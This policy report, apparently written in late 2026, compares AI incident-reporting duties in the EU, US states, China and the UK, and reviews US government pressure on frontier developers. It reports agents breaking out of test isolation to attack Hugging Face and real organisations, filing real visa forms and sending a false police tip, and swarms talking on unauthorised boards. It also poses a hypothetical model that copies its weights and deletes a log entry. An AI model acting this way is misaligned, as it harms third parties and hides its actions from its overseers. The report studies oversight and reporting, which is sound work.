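Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The copy published as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* sets no number of days. Developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, and the safety chapter of that code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), does set deadlines. They run from the moment the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

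- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the reporting period. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model and the developer's response. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must send a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days after that.

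The code covers the "entire model lifecycle", which seems to include testing, but its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or disrupted infrastructure, so a model that escaped and did no damage might not count as one, even though it would meet the code's description of a breach. The code defines a "near miss" separately and calls for information on near misses only when they form a pattern connected to a serious incident.

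In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on one of that summer's incidents, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which is probably wrong because Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

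Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen didn't name the companies, and said some developers had received no request because they were already in close contact with the Commission. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright and training data.

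Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". The EU distinguishes simple requests from requests by formal decision, and the type of request affects how soon a company that refuses faces financial penalties. Euractiv reports that companies are legally required to answer, but that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that didn't reply. A developer could probably stall for some weeks this way.

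The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on another developer's model. Reports through either channel could help officials decide which questions to ask.

In October the office turned to the summer's escapes from testing. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* cites a Euronews report that the Commission found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary accounts inadequate and demanded more information. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers quickly questioned whether the Act applied.

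Their main argument is that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* traces this exclusion to Articles 2(8) and 3(63). A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could still apply if a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, whether a developer must report an escape depends on how much damage it does. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that one of the summer's break-ins was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

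The EU AI Act appears to cover finished models with systemic risk even if their developer uses them only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal use is exempt, except for models with systemic risk. However, the Act defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for use in the EU, so a developer that used its model only in California could argue that it had never put a system into service.

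*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the new powers as allowing evaluation before release. Article 92 does not forbid this, but a developer could contest it by citing the research exclusion.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois legislators have also taken up the subject in SB 315.

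The two laws in California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same way. It means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
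- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

Under this definition, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable until someone is hurt. Only deception by the model is reportable before anyone is harmed. The delay for theft is strange in a law about catastrophic risk, because a government could do most to limit the damage in the days after the theft.

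In California, the developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. The report must include the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York allows 72 hours, or 24 if the danger is imminent, and is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive the reports.

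California requires large developers to send the emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. They must do this every three months, unless they choose another "reasonable schedule" and inform the office in writing. New York requires developers to describe in detail how they govern internal use.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while New York's is $3 million for repeat violations (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Neither sum would worry a company that spends billions on computing. The reports may have more effect than the penalties, because California's law lets the emergency office pass them to federal agencies. Zhang and colleagues add that President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws generally can't override those laws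 without an act of Congress.

### China: AI in the national emergency plan

In February 2025, China published a new National Emergency Response Plan. It listed AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers for mass monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should set up systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response in AI.

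Zhang and colleagues describe how this planning fits with China's AI rules. Under the country's Emergency Response Law, officials handle any emergency in four phases: preparation, monitoring for early signs, response and recovery. In September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They are advisory and create no new duty to report.

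China's binding duties come from the Interim Measures on generative AI, which since August 2023 have required companies to register models that could influence public opinion and to pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Companies must also explain their training data and algorithms if inspectors ask. Chinese officials therefore see a public chatbot earlier than most Western governments do. But the assessments mainly test whether a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. Zhang and colleagues say current rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

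The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the measures do not cover internal deployment. The EU's AI Act similarly excludes pre-market research.

A general cybersecurity rule fills part of the gap. Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report a sufficiently serious incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to report within one hour. These deadlines are far shorter than any in the EU or US laws, but the rule covers damage to networks and data, so a model's dangerous behaviour wouldn't trigger it by itself.

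Zhang and colleagues want China to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if its model becomes dangerously capable. They also propose a dedicated channel between developers and the authorities for reporting incidents. Voluntary promises have produced little information so far. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves but did not publish the results.

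OpenClaw, an AI agent whose code anyone can download, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, and central authorities then restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. China's national cyber emergency team warned that the agent might delete emails or production data by misunderstanding an instruction. The episode shows that regulators can act quickly on a public tool, but it doesn't show that they would have heard about the same behaviour inside a developer's laboratory.

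### The United Kingdom: access by consent

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no statutory powers over developers. It needs a company's consent to test a model before release, to work with a version that has no safeguards, to read internal test results or to learn about a training run. Developers also do not have to tell the institute about incidents, so it may learn of them from the news. They have nevertheless given it a lot of access, because they value its technical staff and have publicly promised to cooperate. This voluntary access is least reliable when a company has something embarrassing to hide.

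In an extreme emergency, UK ministers could probably compel a company to hand over information by making temporary regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and it must have happened or be about to happen. The need for the regulations must also be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days at most. The government didn't use these powers even for COVID-19, so it would be unlikely to use them over an ambiguous test result.

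The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. As introduced, it would require large data centres and certain IT companies to notify their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre of a significant incident within 24 hours, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. The bill doesn't single out AI developers, so it would apply to one only if it ran such a data centre or service in Britain.

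The UK government promised in July 2024 to legislate on developers of the most powerful AI models, but by the autumn of 2026 it had not put a bill before Parliament. Even with a law, Britain would face the problem, raised by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2023, that many of the companies are abroad. It could make reporting a condition of selling in the UK, as the EU does for its own market, but the UK market is much smaller.

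### The duties compared

| Law | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Recipient | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, incident report | Serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | Harm, events, model, response; later the cause | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, information request | Commission's decision to check compliance | Records and other necessary information | Set in each request | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
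| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Date, description, reason it qualifies, any internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or similar if urgent | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Description and reason it qualifies | 72 hours; 24 if life is in danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
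| China, Interim Measures | Public launch of a model that could influence opinion | Registration and security assessment | Before launch | Internet regulator | Warnings, orders or suspension |
| China, cyber incident rule | Serious damage to networks or data | Details of the incident and response | 4 hours for most operators | Provincial internet regulator | Penalties under cybersecurity law |
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier models | Whatever the developer agrees to share | None | AI Security Institute | None |

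### A model copies itself inside the company

Suppose a San Francisco developer is testing an unreleased model in early 2027, when both state laws are in force. The model finds a fault in the test software, copies its weights from secure storage to another of the company's servers, and deletes the log entry that would have revealed the copy. An engineer discovers it at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March. By noon the company has removed the copy, and nobody outside the company has been harmed. The developer sells older models in Europe and has signed the EU's code.

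**New York** has the shortest deadline that might apply, 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. Since nobody was hurt, only the deception part of the definition is relevant. Deleting a log entry looks like deception, but the company could reply that it had designed the test to see whether the model would try to escape, or that the copy never left the company's servers and so didn't increase the risk of a catastrophe. Officials can't dispute either reply if they never hear of the incident.

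**The EU AI Office** would be next to receive a report, on Saturday 6 March. The event fits the code's definition of self-exfiltration well, because the definition only requires the weights to leave secure storage, not the company. But the developer could point out that the model isn't on the market and that no serious harm occurred. The first objection would be weaker if the model were an advanced version of one already on sale, because the code generally treats such versions as the same model. If the developer did report on 6 March and hadn't resolved the incident, it would have to send an update by 3 April.

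**California** might have to wait until Tuesday 16 March, although the company is based there. The same arguments about deception would apply. The next summary of internal risks could mention the escape, but the summary covers the company's assessments, and the company might decide that the escape didn't change them.

The US federal government sets no deadline for reporting. It would learn about the copy if the developer told CAISI voluntarily or if California passed on a report. The Bureau of Industry and Security could send a subpoena, but only after hearing about the incident from someone else. The UK AI Security Institute would also depend on the developer to report it, unless the institute's own staff were running the test.

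If the developer were in Hangzhou instead, it might not have to tell anyone. The Interim Measures wouldn't cover an unreleased model, and a copy removed within hours probably wouldn't do enough damage to trigger the four-hour rule. TC260's guidelines would encourage the company to investigate and learn from the event.

An employee could alert officials before the company files any of these reports, without waiting for its lawyers to decide whether the event meets a reporting definition. SB 53 protects certain staff who tell state or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger, and the AI Office has a whistleblower channel.

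The outcome would also change if the copy reached a cloud company's server in Frankfurt. The Commission could then argue that the escape had affected the EU market. The cloud company might itself have to report under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which requires an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. A German cybersecurity agency could then hear from the company by Tuesday, two days before the developer's first deadline in New York.

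## National security pressure and early government access to models in the United States, 2026

The United States had no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act in 2026, but federal officials still tested unreleased models, influenced which organisations could use a new model first, and forced one developer to withdraw its newest models for almost three weeks. They relied on contracts, voluntary agreements, export controls and threats. Officials learned a lot about frontier models through some of these methods, while others only let them control who could use a model.

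### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version of Claude before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. Once a model was running on military systems, Anthropic couldn't alter it or see the prompts, so the government knew more than the company about how the military used Claude.

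Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law.

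On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

### What the DPA could have compelled

Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the Defense Production Act, which covers contracts and supplies, rather than section 705, which covers obtaining information. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the law would treat three possible demands differently.

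The government could certainly have used Title I to demand priority access to the version of Claude that other customers were buying. Agencies regularly use Title I this way, including for software.

A demand for Claude without the contractual restrictions would have been a closer case. The government could have argued that it wanted the same model on different terms, and that Title I lets the President allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Anthropic could have replied that the restrictions were part of its service and that it sold no unrestricted version. Under Commerce Department rules, a company can normally reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

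The government would have had the weakest case for making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused one of its requests. The comparison only partly helps Anthropic, because the FBI relied on a vaguer law than the DPA.

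These demands concerned what the military could do with a product it already had, and none would have given the government information about Anthropic's unreleased models. Rozenshtein points out that the threat could work without a court victory if it frightened the company into agreeing. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

### The supply-chain designation and the two rulings

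Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws:

- **Section 3252 of Title 10**, on military procurement, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.
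- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA)** covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. His complaint was about missing information, which the department could already partly obtain from the tests it ran before approving a model. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the government's record didn't explain why those tests would be insufficient. On 4 March, two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

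On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them and had denied it a chance to respond before they acted. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. Under the ruling, the department could choose another supplier but could not impose such sweeping penalties on Anthropic.

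On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority based its decision on the word "manipulate", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the court held that this could count as manipulating the product even without a bad motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority also rejected the free-speech claim, because it found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

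The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, so both courts could be right about the definitions, but their accounts of why officials acted are harder to reconcile. The FASCSA designation stays in force for defence procurement despite the California ruling, according to National Law Review's advice to contractors, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

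Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A developer with large government customers could therefore lose far more from exclusion than from the $10,000 maximum fine for ignoring a section 705 subpoena.

The appeal ruling might also help an agency that wanted information. The agency could require test results in its contracts, as Bullock and colleagues suggested in 2024, and stop buying from a developer that refused. It would probably struggle to call that developer a supply-chain risk, though, because withholding a report doesn't change how a product works.

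### Testing agreements with five developers

The government kept learning about Anthropic's models during the dispute, even in the weeks after the President banned the company's products. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos, a new model with advanced hacking abilities, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to the California ruling, Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and it later gave government partners access. The ruling also cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying Mythos around the time of a White House meeting on 17 April.

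On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

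The centre will test models, some with reduced or no safeguards, in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Testing without safeguards gives much more useful results. If the public version of a model refuses a tester's request to break into a network, the tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have broken in. The model's underlying ability matters because someone who stole the weights might be able to remove the safeguard.

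The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier developer. Meta and Nvidia, which also develop frontier models, are not among the five developers with agreements. The announcements do not describe any duty to report training runs or internal deployment.

### What section 3 of Executive Order 14409 provides

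President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its third section, printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to set up a system for reviewing frontier models. They had to work with other agencies, including the Commerce Department's standards institute. The order describes the system as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
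2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The framework must protect the company's secrets and intellectual property.
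4. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

Suppose a developer's staff start using a new model on 1 July. The company plans to give the model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to put it on sale on 1 November. Under the framework, government access would begin on 1 September at the earliest, two months before the public launch and two months after staff began using the model. The developer could ask for a decision on coverage sooner, but the order doesn't require it to. If the company never planned an outside release, the 30-day period would never begin.

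Because the threshold measures only cyber skills, the framework could also miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway, because the order invoked no statute that would support one.

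The clause gives developers limited protection. It restricts only what officials can do under section 3, while section 5 of the order preserves the powers that other laws give agencies and says that the order creates no rights a company can enforce in court. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under its export-control powers, and the developer could not defeat the restriction simply by citing the clause.

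Section 3 might still make mandatory review easier to introduce later. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the government would need a way to measure dangerous capabilities before it could require anyone to pass a test, and that the order creates such a measure.

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's newest models

On 12 June, ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable, but it also ended access for the American public. This was probably because the export rules cover foreign nationals inside the United States, and Anthropic may have had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

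The order relied on the department's power over exports, which Congress did not design for approving domestic product launches. An "is informed" letter, like the one Nvidia received in 2022, would have been a suitable way to impose it. Anthropic could have objected to any such restriction on the grounds that people who use a model over the internet don't receive its weights, so it isn't clear that the company exports anything by answering their questions.

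De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted 19 days, which means it ended around 1 July. She adds that there were no published criteria for the decision and no defined path to reinstatement. Customers therefore had no standard for judging whether the models had become safer or the company had simply reached a deal with the government.

On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of launching it openly as planned. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that the government had asked for the limited launch. It had told officials which partners were taking part. The Trump administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

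De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had early access and that the government published no criteria for choosing them. A power company with early access can use a model to find and fix its own security flaws before attackers get a similar tool, while a smaller power company without early access has to wait.

### The unpublished August framework

The White House finished the framework for section 3 in August but kept it secret and had not published it by 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters a great deal to the UK AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' consent.

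De Mooy accepts that the government should review models with advanced cyber capabilities before release and that some of the tests should stay secret. She wants it to publish which kinds of capability trigger a review, how long a review can last, and how many models it examines each year. Under her proposal, a developer could release its model once the time limit passed, unless the government invoked a specific legal power. If the government restricted a model, the developer would receive written reasons and could appeal to another authority.

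She compares this with the export rules for encryption, which for decades listed the key lengths that made a product subject to export controls, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The comparison supports publishing a threshold, but a cyber threshold would be harder to use. A company can know an encryption product's key length before building it, but it has to test a model to learn how well it hacks. If the test is classified, the company must ask the government for the result.

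The government has also become more secretive about its other testing. According to De Mooy, a few days after the President signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Officials may now know more about frontier models than they did in 2024, but outsiders have fewer ways to check what officials know or whether they understand it.

### Voluntary cooperation or licensing by pressure

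Those who call the order voluntary can cite its text and what companies did before it. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, and Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos two months before the order. Developers also have their own reasons to cooperate. Testers may find a flaw the company missed, and De Mooy suggests that companies could tell customers their model had completed the security review.

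Critics from different political camps think that the system became a licensing requirement in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order was really establishing involuntary preapproval, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, agrees, arguing that OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional when it had just seen what happened to Anthropic under the same officials. The James Madison Institute, which favours free markets, warns that an administration able to delay a launch, and the revenue from it, can extract concessions from the company.

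The Center for American Progress also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. This weakens the claim that officials were simply punishing a critic, but it doesn't make the review voluntary, because a government can act as a licensing authority even when it has a good safety reason for stopping a launch.

Just Security expects that the courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose a permit system that no law authorizes. That is plausible for a formal rule, but informal pressure is harder to challenge. OpenAI agreed to delay its wider launch, so it had no order to contest. Litigation can also take months. Anthropic won its California case six months after the President's ban. A court can sometimes suspend an order within days, but a developer that wants the government's goodwill for its next launch may choose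 not to sue.

In November, a news report also said that officials had considered using the DPA as leverage over Nvidia, the chip designer. The Pentagon denied it. The disputed report adds little to the evidence of informal licensing, which is stronger in the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6.

The testing agreements were therefore much more voluntary than the decisions about release. Developers had accepted testing before the summer's pressure began, and they could lawfully have refused. By late June, a developer that ignored a request to delay a launch had good reason to fear an export-control order.

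### What officials learned and what they controlled

Control over a model's release can look like oversight even when it produces no new information. The table separates the two.

| Episode | What officials could learn | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| DPA threat and supply-chain designation, February and March | Nothing about unreleased models | Use of Claude by agencies and military contractors |
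| Anthropic's Mythos briefings, by April | The model's abilities before outsiders could use it | Nothing |
| CAISI agreements, May | Test results, including for models with reduced safeguards | Nothing |
| Section 3 of the order, June | Cyber capabilities, if the developer takes part | A share in choosing the first users |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable, June | Little, unless Anthropic applied for a licence | Access to both models for 19 days |
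| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, June and July | OpenAI's plans, the models' capabilities and the list of partners | The timing of the broad launch |

Officials learned most from briefings and tests that companies agreed to, and least from the two harshest actions against Anthropic. A formal licensing system would probably have given them more information than the June export controls did, because a developer usually has to submit evidence with its application and the regulator has to keep a file.

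Pressure could also make the voluntary sources less reliable. Anthropic told officials about Mythos in April, and in June the government forced the model and its public version out of service. There is no public evidence that the briefings led to the order, but another developer might still decide it is safer to tell the government less. The safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024 would cover lawsuits, but a developer with a worrying test result would also want to know whether reporting it could prevent its next launch.

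## Incidents involving AI agents and the demand that companies report them, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents had broken into or misused other organisations' computers, mostly during tests. Officials relied on the companies to report these incidents, as they did for access to new models. But the companies were often slow to notice the incidents, so a government could remain uninformed for months even if a developer hid nothing.

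In most of the incidents with known dates, the developer took far longer to discover what had happened than it then took to tell the government and the people affected, or to publish an account after that.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Fortune's coverage date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced this finding on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

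The victim therefore noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI discovered its own part nine days after the attack began and announced it a day later. It is unclear whether the company told federal officials before the announcement, but it could not have done so before 20 July.

METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Isolated agents shouldn't be exchanging messages, so monitoring software for such traffic could probably have raised an alarm much sooner. Only OpenAI could have run that software, but a government could have checked beforehand that it was running.

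### Anthropic's break-ins during testing

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start checking its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July.

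The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, depending on the exact date. Anthropic sent notice three days after the discovery and published its account three days later. Neither of the two organisations it reached had detected anything, although in the most serious case a model had obtained passwords and several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic's account mentions notifying the victims and the contractor that ran the tests, but not any government.

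The records that revealed the break-ins had been available all along. Anthropic acknowledged it could have checked beforehand that the test machines were cut off from the internet, monitored the logs in real time, or reviewed the records more thoroughly. Even a weekly review might have reduced the delay from months to days. Anthropic later extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

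### Visa applications and a false tip to the police

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October did less damage but had taken just as long to become known. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

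It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October, a day before publishing its report, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

On 18 July a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. The department's spam filter caught it, so nobody investigated. According to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the tip on 28 September. *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, gives 7 October as the date of Anthropic's notice to the police, and Reporter.gr also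 places it in that week.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication | Event to publication | First to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Victim already knew | 21 July | 10 days | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's break-ins | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest | Anthropic |
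| Visa application, May | May | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 131 to 161 days | Anthropic |
| Visa applications, August | August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 39 to 69 days | Anthropic |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 83 days | Anthropic |

The police called the delay of about two months unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it. If it had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, as New York will require for critical safety incidents, the police would have heard on 1 October instead of 7 October, reducing the delay from 81 days to 75.

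A reporting deadline can do little about an incident that nobody has noticed. To catch such incidents, a government would have to require developers to monitor their agents and review the logs within a set time. Anthropic has since limited some types of internet access during this phase of training, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Reporter.gr reported that Anthropic also said in its blog post that it now had tools to block such behaviour automatically.

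### What people outside the companies found

Some incidents were discovered because agents left traces on the public internet. A report published on 4 September described how a swarm of agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed within days that its models were involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

Transluce, an outside research lab, recorded a failed attempt by AI agents to carry out a simple attack on the US Education Department's website. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reported that the agents were presumably OpenAI's. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its models had also had unexpected contact with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and said they had read only public information (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe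 of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

No government is known to have detected any of these incidents first, even when the agents were using its own websites. A monitoring centre could look for traces of agents without a developer's permission, for instance by comparing logs from many agencies. This would work best for large swarms. Twenty visa applications left incomplete by agents would be hard to distinguish from those that people abandon, unless the developer had told the department what its agents' traffic looked like.

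### The September accord and the October demand

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. House Speaker Mike Johnson called its commitments voluntary, and Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

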